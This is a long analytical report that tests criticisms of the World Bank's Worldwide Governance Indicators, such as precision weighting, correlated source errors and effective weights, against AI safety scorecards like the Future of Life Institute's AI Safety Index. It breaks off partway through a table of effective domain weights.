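# What the criticisms of the Worldwide Governance Indicators imply for AI safety scorecards

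## What the Worldwide Governance Indicators and AI safety scorecards are

The Worldwide Governance Indicators (WGI) are annual World Bank scores that compare the quality of government in more than 200 economies. AI safety scorecards are much smaller sets of grades that compare companies building advanced AI models on how they handle the dangers of their products. Both are composite indices. Critics have examined how the WGI mislead their users for about two decades, while the scorecards are only a few years old and have had far less scrutiny. Whether the criticisms of the WGI also apply to the scorecards depends largely on how the scorecards' makers construct them.

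### Composite indices

A composite index is a single score that combines several separate measures, called indicators. The average on a school report is one example, with each subject grade as an indicator. Suppose a school grades each pupil in mathematics, history and sport, turns the letters into numbers (4 for an A, 3 for a B, 2 for a C) and averages the three. The school has to decide which subjects to include, how far apart to set an A and a B, and how much weight to give each subject. A pupil with an A in mathematics, a B in sport and a C in history averages 3.0, as does a pupil with three Bs, so a parent who sees only the averages cannot tell the two apart.

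A component's stated weight is the share of the total that the index's rules give it, which for sport is one third. Its effective weight is how much it contributes to the differences between final scores. If the sport teacher gives every pupil a B, sport keeps its stated weight of one third but has an effective weight of zero, because the order of the pupils depends only on mathematics and history. A component's effective weight grows with the spread of its scores and with its correlation with the other components, since components that rise and fall together push the total in the same direction.

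The WGI and the AI scorecards draw mostly on other people's material. A source is any survey, expert rating, document or benchmark (a standard test for AI models) that supplies them with data.

### The Worldwide Governance Indicators

The economists Daniel Kaufmann, Aart Kraay and Pablo Zoido published the first WGI in 1999. The scores now start in 1996, and the World Bank's *What's new in the World Development Indicators, October 2026* (2026) announced data up to 2025. Governance, for this purpose, means the traditions and institutions through which people exercise authority in a country. Jiang, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *The Worldwide Governance Indicators*, the World Bank's current account of its method, divide it into six dimensions:

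- Voice and Accountability: whether citizens can choose their government, get information and hold officials to account.
- Political Stability: how secure the government is against violent, coercive or unconstitutional challenge.
- Government Effectiveness: the quality of public services, the civil service and policymaking.
- Regulatory Quality: the government's ability to make rules that help private business to develop.
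- Rule of Law: how far people respect the rules of society, with attention to contracts, property, police, courts and crime.
- Control of Corruption: how far officials and elites use public power for private gain.

The World Bank builds the Worldwide Governance Indicators from more than 400 existing indicators and collects no new data itself. These come from 35 sources, all of which record perceptions. Fourteen are surveys of households or firms, such as the Gallup World Poll. The other 21 are expert assessments from development banks, non-governmental organisations such as Freedom House, and commercial firms that sell ratings of country risk. Jiang and colleagues defend the reliance on perceptions partly on the practical grounds that corruption leaves few records and that a firm deciding whether to invest acts on what it expects of the courts, whatever the law says. They concede that ideology,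 expectations and recent events can influence these perceptions.

The World Bank turns these sources into scores in four steps. First, staff assign each question to one dimension, or at most two. Second, they convert every answer to a scale from 0 to 1, so that an answer of 2 on a scale from 1 to 4 becomes (2 − 1)/(4 − 1) = 0.33, and average all the questions that one source contributes to a dimension. A long questionnaire therefore counts as one signal, just as a short one does. Third, they take a weighted average of the sources using an unobserved components model, a statistical model that treats each source as a noisy signal of a quality nobody can observe directly. Each source gets a precision weight, proportional to one divided by its estimated error variance. The result usually lies between −2.5 and 2.5. Fourth, they convert it to a scale from 0 to 100, where 0 represents an imaginary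 country with the worst possible rating from every representative source and 100 represents one with the best.

Not every source covers every country. The typical country's score is based on about nine sources, according to the World Bank's *Frequently Asked Questions*. Every score comes with a margin of error, a 90 percent interval within which the true value probably lies.

The World Bank publishes no overall governance score, and Jiang and colleagues give two reasons. Such a score would be too broad to interpret. Many sources also contribute to more than one dimension, so the dimensions correlate partly because they share inputs, which would make it hard to calculate an accurate margin of error for the total. The best-known AI scorecard does publish an overall score.

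Officially, the scores are a first look, too coarse to guide particular reforms, but people use them for more consequential purposes. The Millennium Challenge Corporation, a US government agency that gives grants to poorer countries, uses WGI scores to help decide which countries qualify, and the World Bank asked it, among other bodies, for comments on the latest revision of the indicators. Governments also advertise good results. In October 2026, Qatar's National Planning Council announced that the country led its region in political stability and rule of law (The Peninsula, *Qatar ranks first regionally in key 2026 Worldwide Governance Indicators*, 2026).

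That revision appeared in December 2025, after a new team at the World Bank took over the project. *The Worldwide Governance Indicators* (Kaufmann and Kraay, 2024) reported 35 sources before the revision, and there were still 35 afterwards, but the list changed. The team added three household surveys (the Arab Barometer, the Asian Barometer and the Eurobarometer). It dropped two sources because each was produced by a single national government, and a third because it was not designed to compare countries. It also removed 27 political indicators because it judged that the evidence tying them to economic development was weak, that they were too vague, or that they described things outside a government's control. Removing these indicators made little difference to the results, since scores for the two affected dimensions correlate at 0.99 with and without them.

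The 0–100 scale is also new, and the world average can now change from year to year, whereas earlier editions fixed it at zero. The team recalculated every score back to 1996 to reflect these changes, so a figure downloaded in 2024 may not match today's figure for the same country and year.

### Scorecards for AI developers

From here on, "scorecard" means a published composite index or set of grades that compares AI developers on safety. The AI Safety Index has the widest scope. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from new technologies, published the first edition in November 2024, covering six developers, and further editions in July 2025, December 2025 and July 2026. A panel of outside experts assigns the grades.

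SaferAI, a non-profit research organisation that specialises in risk management, has a narrower focus. It rates safety frameworks, which are developers' published policies on identifying and managing severe risks from their models. It assesses each framework under four headings: how the developer identifies risks, how it analyses them and sets thresholds, how it reduces them, and who in the company is accountable for this work. The method can assess almost nothing about a developer that has not published a framework. SaferAI last updated its ranking in July 2026.

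AI Lab Watch is the project of one researcher, Zach Stein-Perlman, who evaluated in technical detail what leading developers were doing to prevent catastrophic risks. He last updated it in September 2025, so it does not cover models released in 2026. His companion project examines the safety claims developers make about their models.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, from Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models, measures how much developers of foundation models disclose. Foundation models are large general-purpose models on which others can build products. The Stanford team checks each developer against 100 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether it has revealed where its training data came from, and adds up the points. Editions appeared in October 2023, May 2024 and December 2025. The index belongs with the safety scorecards because outsiders can judge little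 about a developer's safety practices without disclosure, although a developer can be open and still be careless.

These scorecards have different publishers but share some questions and evidence. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) takes its indicators for safety frameworks from SaferAI and builds on AI Lab Watch's record of published safety research. SaferAI also supplied the evidence behind SaferAI's own ratings. The institute's reviewers assign their own grades, but if SaferAI had misread a framework, the same misreading could appear in both publications. Statisticians call a mistake that several sources share a correlated error, and it makes the sources' agreement weaker evidence than it looks. To avoid one form of this problem, the World Bank's rules exclude any index compiled from other governance indicators, such as Transparency International's Corruption Perceptions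 Index.

### The AI Safety Index of July 2026, step by step

The Summer 2026 edition of the AI Safety Index covers nine developers and 37 indicators. The institute kept 35 indicators from the previous edition and added one on major safety incidents and one on military use of AI. It groups the indicators into six domains, and reviewers grade each domain as a whole. Domains play the same role as the WGI's dimensions.

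- Risk Assessment (6 indicators) covers tests of current models for dangerous capabilities, by the developer itself and by outsiders, and rewards for people who report flaws.
- Current Harms (9 indicators) covers results on four sets of safety benchmarks, user privacy, the marking of AI-made content, past incidents and military use. One indicator concerns protection against fine-tuning, further training that can strip out a model's safeguards. This is hardest to prevent for an open-weight model, whose published parameters let others run and alter it.
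- Safety Frameworks (4 indicators) follows SaferAI's four headings.
- Existential Safety (4 indicators) covers preparation for future systems that match or exceed human abilities: the developer's strategy, its monitoring and control of models used inside the company, its safety research and its support for outside researchers.
- Governance and Accountability (4 indicators) has one indicator on the company's legal structure and three on whistleblowing.
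- Information Sharing (10 indicators) covers technical openness, incident reporting, public candour about extreme risks, conduct towards proposed laws and five voluntary acts of cooperation, one of which is answering the institute's own survey.

To choose the developers, the institute started with a public leaderboard of model performance as of April 11, 2026. It also considered whether companies were still investing in advanced models, and wanted at least one company each from North America, Europe and Asia. DeepSeek no longer had a model in the top ten on that date, but the institute kept it for one more edition. The French company Mistral is new to the table.

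The institute's staff gathered the evidence they could find up to June 3, 2026, from developers' technical reports and policies, research papers, benchmark results, news reports and assessments by independent researchers. They also sent a 35-question survey to the nine developers, five of which answered. They sorted the results into grading sheets by indicator and company, with notes on Chinese regulation, the European Union's code of practice and American state laws. The institute acknowledges that it cannot verify what companies report about themselves and has to assume that official documents are truthful.

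Seven reviewers then graded from these sheets. The panel consists of the head of an advocacy group and academics in machine learning and AI governance, including Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley. Reviewers worked on the domains that suited their expertise, so a domain's grade may come from fewer than seven people. In each of those domains, they gave every developer a single letter grade. No rule fixed how much each indicator should count towards that grade, so in Risk Assessment one reviewer could treat a missing outside audit as decisive while another gave more credit for the breadth of internal testing. The grading sheets did include a scale of absolute standards, so that reviewers would not grade developers relative to each other.

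The institute converts the letters to numbers on the American grade-point scale, with 4.3 for an A+, 4.0 for an A and so on down to 0.7 for a D− and 0 for an F. It then averages the reviewers' grades in each domain. If three reviewers gave a developer a B, a C+ and a C, its score for that domain would be (3.0 + 2.3 + 2.0)/3 = 2.43. The overall score is the average of the six domain scores. Every domain therefore has a stated weight of one sixth, and the four indicators on governance together count for as much as the ten on information sharing.

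The results are below, with each developer's overall grade in the December 2025 edition for comparison.

| Developer | Overall score | Overall grade | Grade, Dec. 2025 | Risk Assessment | Current Harms | Safety Frameworks | Existential Safety | Governance & Accountability | Information Sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | C+ | C+ | B− | B− | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B− |
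| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C | C+ | C | C | D | C− | B− |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D | D+ | D− | C− | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D− | D | F | C− | D− | F | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D− | D− | F | C− | D− | F | D− | D |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D | D− | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | D | F | D− | F | F | F | D− |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | none | F | F | F | F | F | D− |

Anthropic leads or shares the lead in every column, but its best grade is a B+ and its overall score is a C+. Existential Safety is the weakest domain, with six Fs and no grade above a D+. Information Sharing is the only domain in which no company failed.

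For all nine developers, averaging the six domain letters gives a lower number than the published overall score, by between 0.06 and 0.31. Anthropic's letters average 2.55, for example, but its published score is 2.66, and Z.ai's average 0.57, but its published score is 0.88. Rounding down would explain the gap. The table gives each developer the highest overall letter whose threshold its score reaches, so OpenAI's 2.28 is a C because a C+ starts at 2.3, and xAI's 0.65 is an F because a D− starts at 0.7. (The institute's text gives OpenAI a C+ at one point, but the C in its table fits this rule.) If the institute rounds domain scores down in the same way, an F in a domain can stand for any score from 0 to just under 0.7.

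A third of the 54 domain grades are Fs, so the letters lose considerable detail, especially at the bottom of the table. Scores calculated from the letters alone would put Alibaba Cloud ahead of Z.ai, 0.68 to 0.57, but the published scores put Z.ai ahead by 0.01. The exact domain scores would settle such questions, but the institute's table gives only letters for the domains, and the individual reviewers' grades are confidential.

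### Testing a criticism of one index on another

The WGI and the AI Safety Index both group many inputs under a few headings and produce a numerical score. This similarity does not show that they share a fault, because the cause of a fault in one index may be absent from the other. Testing whether a criticism of the WGI also applies to the AI Safety Index means identifying the mechanism behind the criticism, stating the condition that mechanism needs, and checking whether the AI Safety Index meets it.

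The halo effect, in which a rater's overall impression influences ratings of separate qualities, can occur only if raters form that impression before they grade the parts. A criticism of construct validity, which is whether a measure captures the concept it is named after, applies only if there is a gap between the evidence the compilers collect and the quality they name. Both conditions can arise whether the subjects are countries or companies, and checking for either requires details of who graded what, and from which evidence.

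One old complaint about the WGI is that, before the 2025 revision, the World Bank set the world average to zero every year. A country whose government had improved could therefore see its score fall if other countries had improved more, and the scores could never show a trend for the world as a whole. This problem arises when compilers tie each year's scores to that year's average.

The AI Safety Index does not meet this condition. Its reviewers grade against absolute standards, and nobody adjusts the results to a fixed mean afterwards. Among the eight developers graded in both of the last two editions, four overall letter grades fell and one rose, and the average value of the eight grades dropped from about 1.4 to 1.1. If the mean were fixed, the average of the scores behind those grades could not have fallen.

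So the complaint does not apply here, except that a reviewer who sees nine companies' evidence side by side may unintentionally grade them against each other, whatever the instructions are. A developer could then lose marks because its competitors improved. Outsiders cannot check for this while the individual grades are confidential.

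## How the World Bank's model weights its sources

The World Bank gives its 35 sources unequal weights when it calculates a country's score, and it derives those weights from the scores the sources give. Another old complaint about the WGI is that this method gives more weight to sources that agree with one another, even if they agree because they make the same mistakes. Whether the complaint is right, and whether an AI scorecard could have the same fault, depends on the details of the calculation.

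### The model

The World Bank applies its unobserved components model to each of the six dimensions separately. The model assumes that the score a source gives a country is a linear function of the country's true quality of governance, plus an error. Jiang and colleagues write this as:

y(c,k,t) = α(k) + β(k) × [g(c,t) + ε(c,k,t)]

The letters c, k and t stand for the country, the source and the year. The other symbols have these meanings:

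- y is the score that the source gives the country, on the scale from 0 to 1.
- g is the country's true level of governance. The model assumes that g follows a bell curve across countries, with a standard deviation of one and a mean, μ(t), that can change from year to year. Over the whole period since 1996 the mean is zero.
- ε is the source's error for that country. A source's errors average zero and have a variance of σ²(k), which is larger for less reliable sources.
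- α and β translate governance into the source's own units. Errors aside, α is the score the source gives a country at the long-run world average, and β is how much the score rises when governance improves by one standard deviation.

The model needs α and β because sources use the same scale differently. Suppose one source has an α of 0.6 and a β of 0.1, because it gives nearly every country a score between 0.4 and 0.8. A second source has an α of 0.5 and a β of 0.25. A score of 0.7 from the first source and a score of 0.75 from the second both mean that the country is one standard deviation above average.

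"Error" here includes experts' mistakes, chance variation in survey samples, and any mismatch between what a source measures and the dimension it is used to estimate. A household survey might measure everyday bribery perfectly and still have a large error variance as a source for Control of Corruption, because that dimension also covers corruption among ministers.

### From error variances to a score

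To score a country, the World Bank first converts each source's figure into units of governance, x(k) = [y − α(k)]/β(k). It then gives each source a precision weight:

w(k) = [1/σ²(k)] / [1 + Σ 1/σ²]

The sign Σ means "add up", here over every source that covers the country. The country's estimate is the world average plus the weighted sum of the sources' distances from it:

estimate = μ(t) + Σ w(k) × [x(k) − μ(t)]

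The standard deviation of this estimate, which shows how far from it the true value is likely to lie, is:

standard deviation = 1/√(1 + Σ 1/σ²)

In an invented example, sources A, B and C have error variances of 0.25, 0.5 and 1, and the world average is zero. The sources' precisions are 4, 2 and 1, which add up to 7, so the denominator of every weight is 1 + 7 = 8.

| | Error variance | Precision | Weight |
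|---|---|---|---|
| Source A | 0.25 | 4 | 4/8 = 0.5 |
| Source B | 0.5 | 2 | 2/8 = 0.25 |
| Source C | 1 | 1 | 1/8 = 0.125 |
| World average | 1 | 1 | 1/8 = 0.125 |

If A puts a country at 1 while B and C put it at 0, the estimate is 0.5. If only C puts it at 1, the estimate is 0.125. In both cases the standard deviation is 1/√8, or about 0.35.

The 1 in the denominator comes from the last row of the table. Without any sources, the best guess for a country is the world average, with an uncertainty of one standard deviation because countries differ by that much. The world average therefore acts like another source with an error variance of one, which pulls every estimate towards the average. For example, if A, B and C all place a country at 1, its estimate is 0.875.

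The pull toward the world average is stronger for a country with less evidence. If C alone covers a country, C's weight rises to 1/(1 + 1) = 0.5, and the world average has the other half. The standard deviation rises to 1/√2, or 0.71. A rating of 1 from C then gives an estimate of 0.5, and C would have to rate the country 1.75 to match the estimate for the country that all three sources rated 1. Similarly, a rating of −1 from C alone gives −0.5, while three sources that agreed on −1 would give −0.875. This adjustment is sensible if countries with few sources resemble the rest of the world, but it makes their estimates too high if they tend to be worse governed.

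The world average has little effect on most countries' estimates. A country typically has nine sources. If each had an error variance of 0.5, their total precision would be 18. The world average would then get a weight of 1/19, or about 5 percent, and the estimate would have a standard deviation of 0.23.

### Where the error variances come from

The World Bank infers a source's error variance from how well the source agrees with others, because calculating it directly would require knowing the true quality of governance. This method assumes that different sources make independent errors. Kaufmann, Kraay and Mastruzzi (2010) explain in *The Worldwide Governance Indicators* that, under this assumption, two sources can be correlated only because both measure the same underlying governance.

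A, B and C show how the inference works. In the model, the share of the variation in a source's scores that reflects governance is 1/(1 + σ²), which is 0.80 for A, 0.67 for B and 0.50 for C. The correlation between two sources is the square root of the product of their shares, which is 0.730 for A and B, 0.632 for A and C, and 0.577 for B and C. An analyst who knew only these three correlations could calculate A's share as 0.730 × 0.632/0.577 = 0.80, and then its error variance as 1/0.80 − 1 = 0.25.

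The World Bank does the same on a larger scale. It pools all years since 1996 and uses principal components analysis, a standard method for extracting what several variables have in common. The less a source correlates with the others, the larger the error variance it is assigned, whatever the cause of the disagreement. Jiang and colleagues note that estimating each year separately can produce extremely large error variances when a source happens to correlate very weakly with the others that year.

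This step uses only sources that cover countries of all regions and income levels. It excludes a survey confined to Africa, for example, because the average African country may differ from the average country in the world. The World Bank compares the scores from regional and other partial sources with a preliminary estimate built from the global sources, corrects for the error in that estimate, and treats the remaining scatter as each source's own error.

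The model weights other sources by how closely they agree with an estimate based on the global sources. Control of Corruption has eight global sources: four expert assessments, two surveys of firms, one source that combines experts with a household survey, and only one pure household survey, the Gallup World Poll. The weight of Afrobarometer, which interviews citizens across Africa, therefore depends on its agreement with an estimate that comes largely from experts and business managers. If African citizens see something that those groups miss, the model treats the difference as Afrobarometer's error.

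### The case against the weights

The criticism can be set out in four steps:

1. The World Bank estimates each source's error variance from its agreement with other sources.
2. Sources may agree because they are accurate or because they share errors.
3. The model rules out shared errors by assumption, so all agreement counts as accuracy.
4. Sources that share errors therefore get more weight than they deserve, and independent sources get less.

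Kaufmann and Kraay, two of the founders of the WGI, accept this logic. In their 2024 account of the method, they write that if two sources agree mostly because of shared errors, they should get less weight, not more. They add that if anyone could measure how correlated the sources' errors are, the same model would discount those sources properly. But they dispute whether the sources share errors to a degree that matters.

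In an invented example, two rating firms and a household survey are equally reliable, each with a true error variance of 1. The firms' analysts read the same reports, and their errors have a correlation of 0.5. The survey's errors are independent of theirs. The two firms' scores have a correlation of 0.75 with each other, but each has a correlation of only 0.5 with the survey's. Working backwards from these correlations as before, the model gets the wrong error variances.

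| | Each rating firm | Household survey |
|---|---|---|
| True error variance | 1 | 1 |
| Error variance the model infers | 0.33 | 2 |
| Weight in the model | 0.40 | 0.07 |
| Weight if the shared errors were known | 0.20 | 0.30 |

The survey should get more weight than either firm because it contributes information the other sources do not, but the model gives it almost no weight. The model also overstates its accuracy. It reports a standard deviation of 0.37, but its estimates are typically off by about 0.63.

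The actual weights are consistent with this explanation. Jiang and colleagues name six sources among those with relatively large weights in several dimensions: the country assessments of the African Development Bank and the World Bank itself, the ratings of the Economist Intelligence Unit and S&P Global, Freedom House's discontinued *Countries at the Crossroads*, and the World Justice Project's *Rule of Law Index*. They stress that these sources come from development banks, non-governmental organisations and commercial firms, but the sources' methods are much less varied. Five of the six are expert assessments, and the World Justice Project combines experts with a household survey. None is purely a survey of households or firms, although surveys supply almost a quarter of all WGI observations.

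Two of the six, from the African Development Bank and the World Bank, are also much alike. Each bank asks its own economists to score countries on similar questionnaires and uses the results to decide how to divide up cheap loans. The two sets of scores may therefore share some errors, though the overlap in questions doesn't prove it.

This doesn't show that the weights are wrong. Experts who follow a detailed scoring guide may be more consistent than survey respondents, who answer a few broad questions and, in badly governed countries, may be afraid to answer honestly. The model would produce a list like this one whether the experts were accurate or copied one another.

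### The World Bank's replies

The dispute peaked in 2006, when four papers criticised the WGI. Kaufmann, Kraay and Mastruzzi (2007) responded in *The worldwide governance indicators project*, where they grouped the objections into eleven and rejected them all. Two of the eleven concern whether the sources are independent and how that affects the scores. Arndt and Oman, who surveyed the available governance data, also praised the WGI as "probably the most carefully constructed governance indicators". Knack criticised the WGI in a study of corruption trends in Europe and Central Asia between 2002 and 2005. The other two papers, by Kurtz and Schrank and by Thomas, were mainly or wholly about the WGI.

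Kaufmann and colleagues answered the criticism that the sources are not independent by arguing that even if sources rely on similar data or reports, they may correlate simply because they are accurate. They are right that high correlation doesn't prove copying or shared error. But it doesn't prove accuracy either, and the weights depend on treating it as accuracy.

The World Bank has rules to limit the problem. It averages each source's questions partly because the same analyst may have answered them all. Kaufmann and Kraay stopped using the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development's transition indicators once that bank began to compile them from other data. They also counted two human rights datasets as a single source, because researchers had coded both from the same reports by the US State Department and Amnesty International. Such rules address only the dependence that a source's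 documentation reveals, so they cannot account for analysts at different firms reading the same newspapers. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that different experts' judgements may overlap in some cases.

To look for hidden dependence, Kaufmann and Kraay compared how closely four commercial rating firms agreed with each other and how closely they agreed with two surveys of business executives. Critics often suspect the firms of groupthink, and the surveys' errors seemed less likely to match those of the firms. If the firms copied one another, their ratings should correlate more strongly with each other than with the surveys. If they adjusted their ratings to fit those of their competitors, the correlations among them should also rise over time. Using data for every year since 2005, Kaufmann and Kraay found that in five of the six dimensions, the firms agreed with the surveys about as well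 as they agreed with each other, and the correlations among the firms stayed flat or fell slightly.

This is the best evidence on the World Bank's side. The test is demanding in one respect, since accurate ratings could also make the firms agree more with each other than with the surveys, and Kaufmann and Kraay would have counted that against themselves. Its weakness is that they chose these six sources because all of them assess governance from a business point of view. An error common to risk analysts and executives, such as mistaking a business-friendly government for an honest one, would raise both sets of correlations equally. The test includes no household surveys, which would have made a tougher comparison. Kaufmann and Kraay call their evidence "suggestive, not conclusive".

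Critics, Thomas in particular, also complained about access to the data behind the scores. Kaufmann and colleagues called these complaints exaggerated, because most of the data were public. At the time they published the individual indicators from all but three sources, and by 2010 they were also putting every source's weight online for every year. Loayza, Jiang and colleagues supply the code for the latest edition and its tests in *Worldwide Governance Indicators (WGI) Methodology Update Reproducibility Package*. The main remaining limit is that users have to buy the original data from commercial providers, which produce two of the six heavily weighted products. Users can see from the published weights how much each source counts, but not whether it earned that weight by being accurate.

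### The sensitivity tests

Even if the weights are wrong, the error may not matter much, because the sources agree so closely. In 2010, Kaufmann and colleagues estimated that precision weighting produced margins of error only about 20 percent smaller than a simple average would, and found that the choice of weights mostly had little effect on rankings.

In the first of three tests for the revised WGI, Jiang and colleagues gave every source the same weight. They put the global sources into common units and averaged them, adjusted each regional source to match that average for the countries it covers, and took a simple mean of all the sources. The resulting scores for 2024 correlated with the model's at 0.97 or higher in every dimension.

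To test whether the results depended on any single source, Jiang and colleagues ran the model 35 times, leaving out a different source each time. Correlations with the full results ranged from 0.96 to 1.00.

Jiang and colleagues also tested their practice of carrying old data forward. When a source publishes only every few years, the World Bank reuses its last figure until a new one appears. Leaving out the reused figures hardly changed scores (all correlations exceeded 0.99), except in a few countries with very little coverage, but it raised the average standard error by 3 to 8 percent, depending on the dimension. They take this as evidence that the practice improves precision. But part of the gain comes from treating a figure that may be two years old as new, which is harmless only if perceptions change slowly.

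The equal-weights result is reassuring for broad comparisons, but an earlier version of the test found that the weights matter for some countries, mainly in two of the six dimensions. Using 2023 data and the old method, Kaufmann and Kraay counted the countries whose equal-weight scores fell outside the 90 percent interval around their official scores. The share was below 5 percent in four dimensions, but it was 17 percent in Rule of Law and 24 percent, or about 50 countries, in Political Stability. This is surprising because Political Stability also had the highest correlation between the two sets of scores, at 0.99, which leaves little room for large differences. Kaufmann and Kraay do not explain it. Jiang and colleagues report only correlations for the revised scores, so it is unclear whether the problem persists.

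The choice of inputs appears to matter more than the way the World Bank combines them. When Jiang and colleagues compared the old and new scores for 2023, changes to the sources and indicators accounted for most of the difference in five dimensions. Changes to the model mattered more only in Regulatory Quality.

### What a high correlation can hide

A correlation across 200 countries mostly reflects the large differences between them. On Government Effectiveness, Mauritius scores far above Guatemala and Zambia, and probably would under any reasonable weights. Zambia's lead over Guatemala is smaller than the margins of error, and changing the weights could reverse their order with almost no effect on the correlation.

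By a rough calculation, a country near the middle of a table of 200 could move about 20 places between two sets of scores with a correlation of 0.97. If each set has a standard deviation of one, the typical gap between a country's two scores is √(2 × 0.03), or about 0.25, which covers that many places if the scores follow a bell curve. With a correlation of 0.99, the gap still covers about 11 places. Scores are further apart at either end of the table, so countries there would move fewer places. An aid agency with a cut-off near the middle could therefore reach different decisions under two sets of weights that appear almost identical in the tests.

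A high correlation also doesn't rule out badly wrong weights. In the invented case of the two rating firms and the survey, the model gave the survey less than a quarter of the weight it should have. Its scores would still have a correlation of 0.97 with equal-weight scores, the same figure that Jiang and colleagues treat as a sign of robustness. The equal-weight scores would be somewhat better, with a correlation of 0.83 with true governance, compared with 0.79 for the model's scores. The example is extreme, because the WGI use many more than three sources.

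Equal weights aren't neutral either when sources share errors. If one rater copies another, a simple average counts the same opinion twice. Most of the sources are expert assessments, so an error common to the experts would have a large influence even with equal weights. Shared errors also limit the leave-one-out test, because removing one rater leaves the others with the same mistake in place.

Neither test can detect errors that all the sources share. Suppose the survey in the example shared the firms' errors to the same degree, perhaps because everyone tends to think well of governments in rich countries (a halo effect). All three sources would then have correlations of 0.75 with each other, so the model would weight them equally, and its scores would have a correlation of 1.00 with equal-weight scores. The model's reported standard deviation would be 0.32, but the typical error would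 be about 0.66.

### When the criticism would apply to a scorecard

The full criticism applies to an AI scorecard only if its compilers weight sources by how much they agree and those sources share errors. The AI Safety Index does not meet the first condition, because a reviewer who disagrees with the rest of the panel has the same influence as everyone else. The index therefore cannot reward conformity in the way the WGI might.

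The index does appear to meet the other condition. All its reviewers grade from the same staff-prepared sheets, so a mistake or omission in the sheets can affect every grade. Averaging reduces independent errors but not shared ones. Suppose seven reviewers grade a domain and each has an error variance of 1. The average grade would have a standard deviation of 0.38 if their errors were independent, and 0.76 if the errors had a correlation of 0.5.

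Publishing the reviewers' individual grades would help, but it would not show how much error the reviewers share. Close agreement could mean that they all judged a developer correctly or that they all relied on the same faulty summary. A better check would follow Kaufmann and Kraay's comparison between rating firms and surveys. The Future of Life Institute could ask a few more reviewers to collect their own evidence on the same developers, without seeing the sheets, and compare their grades with the panel's. If the panel's members agreed with each other much more than with these outsiders, shared evidence would be a likely reason.

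## Stated and effective weights in AI safety scorecards

The World Bank publishes no overall governance score, so it doesn't have to decide whether corruption matters more than political stability. AI safety scorecards do include overall scores, which requires deciding how much an outside audit counts relative to a whistleblowing policy. Gisselquist (2014), in *Developing and evaluating governance indexes*, distinguishes two grounds for weighting a component: confidence in its accuracy, and its importance. The World Bank uses a model to estimate how accurate its sources are and weights them accordingly. Scorecard weights are mostly based on importance, which no model can estimate.

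Gisselquist, a political scientist who helped design an index of African governance, thinks people argue too much about whether weights are correct, since theories of governance rarely specify how much each part matters. Theories of AI safety are no more specific. She considers it more important that outsiders can replicate an index and that its results hold under other reasonable choices.

### Who chooses the weights

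The AI Safety Index weights its six domains equally, but the Future of Life Institute's reviewers choose their own weights for the indicators within each domain. Neither readers nor the graded developers can see those weights. The institute may not know them either, because its published procedure includes no step for recording them, and a reviewer who forms a general judgement of the evidence may never settle on any numbers. Outsiders can't infer the weights from the grades. The institute publishes no numerical scores for single indicators, and even if it did, nine rounded letter grades would be too few to determine the weights of the ten indicators in Information Sharing.

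SaferAI publishes its weights. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the frameworks of 12 developers on 65 indicators, grouped into four domains with a stated weight of one quarter each. Within each domain, they weighted the indicators by their own assessment of each one's importance for managing risk. These weights are as much a matter of judgement as those of the AI Safety Index's reviewers, but anyone can see them and try others.

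OpenAI's score for risk identification shows how the weights work. Coverage of known risks counts for 40 percent of that domain, the search for unknown risks for 20 percent, and risk modelling (working out how a danger could lead to actual harm) for 40 percent. OpenAI scored 62.5, 0 and 18 percent on these, so its domain score is 0.4 × 62.5 + 0.2 × 0 + 0.4 × 18 = 32 percent. Meta, which was weaker on known risks but scored 41 percent on modelling, got 23 percent. A reader who thinks modelling deserves 60 percent and known risks only 20 can recalculate the scores, which puts Meta ahead of OpenAI by 28 percent to 23.

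AI Lab Watch (2025) publishes a weight for each of its seven domains, ranging from 27 percent for risk assessment to 6 percent for planning. Zach Stein-Perlman chose the weights according to how important a domain currently is for safety and how much signal its indicators provide. He therefore combines both of Gisselquist's grounds, but by judgement instead of a model, and describes the weights and many of the scores as "largely judgment calls". In *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*, Stein-Perlman (2025) admitted to doubts about his numbers, and a reader asked why the site had so many numbers. Stein-Perlman replied that they convey real information and that he knew of no better substitute.

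A critic of the World Bank's weights has to argue about the sources' errors, because nobody chose the weights. Disputing SaferAI's or Stein-Perlman's weights means arguing about what matters for safety. Critics of the AI Safety Index can argue on those grounds about the weights of its six domains, but not about those of the 37 indicators inside them.

### How effective weights differ from stated weights

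Even a published weight can mislead, because a component's effective weight may be quite different. Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli (2011), in *Ratings and rankings*, examined this problem in six indices. They credit the idea of an effective weight to Stanley and Wang, who worked on the scoring of psychological tests in the 1960s. The effective weight of a domain is:

stated weight × (spread of the domain ÷ spread of the total) × correlation of the domain with the total

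Spread here means the standard deviation. The domains' effective weights add up to 100 percent, so each can be read as a share of the variance in the totals.

Paruolo and colleagues give the example of a university dean who averages three scores for each member of staff: publications, teaching and administrative work. The scores have the same spread, teaching and administration have a correlation of 0.7, and neither is correlated with publications. Each score has a stated weight of one third, but by the formula above, the effective weights are about 23 percent for publications and 39 percent for each of the other two. People who score well on teaching tend to score well on administration, so differences in those two scores add up in the total. A researcher could fairly complain that the dean's equal weights undervalue research.

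Real indices have the same problem. In the 2009 edition of the Human Development Index, a United Nations measure of health, education and income, the four indicators had stated weights from 11 to 33 percent. Paruolo and colleagues found that all four were roughly equally important to the results because they were strongly correlated. They called weights in such cases "little more than cosmetic". In most of the indices they examined, they also found that no set of positive weights could have given the indicators the importance the compilers intended.

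### Effective weights in the AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute does not publish effective weights, so the figures below were calculated for this report from its letter grades, converted to grade points. They are approximate because the letter grades are rounded. The 2025 columns assume that the institute weighted the domains equally in that year too, which fits its published totals.

| Domain | Spread, July 2026 | Correlation with total, July 2026 | Effective weight, July 2026 | Effective weight, Dec. 2025 | Effective weight, July 2025 |
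|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk Assessment | 1.01 | 0.94 | 18.9% | 21.4% | 19.5% |
| Current Harms | 0.90 | 0.82 | 14.6% | 12.3% | 16.5% |
| Safety Frameworks | 0.93 | 0.96 | 17.5% | 19.8% | 15.5% |
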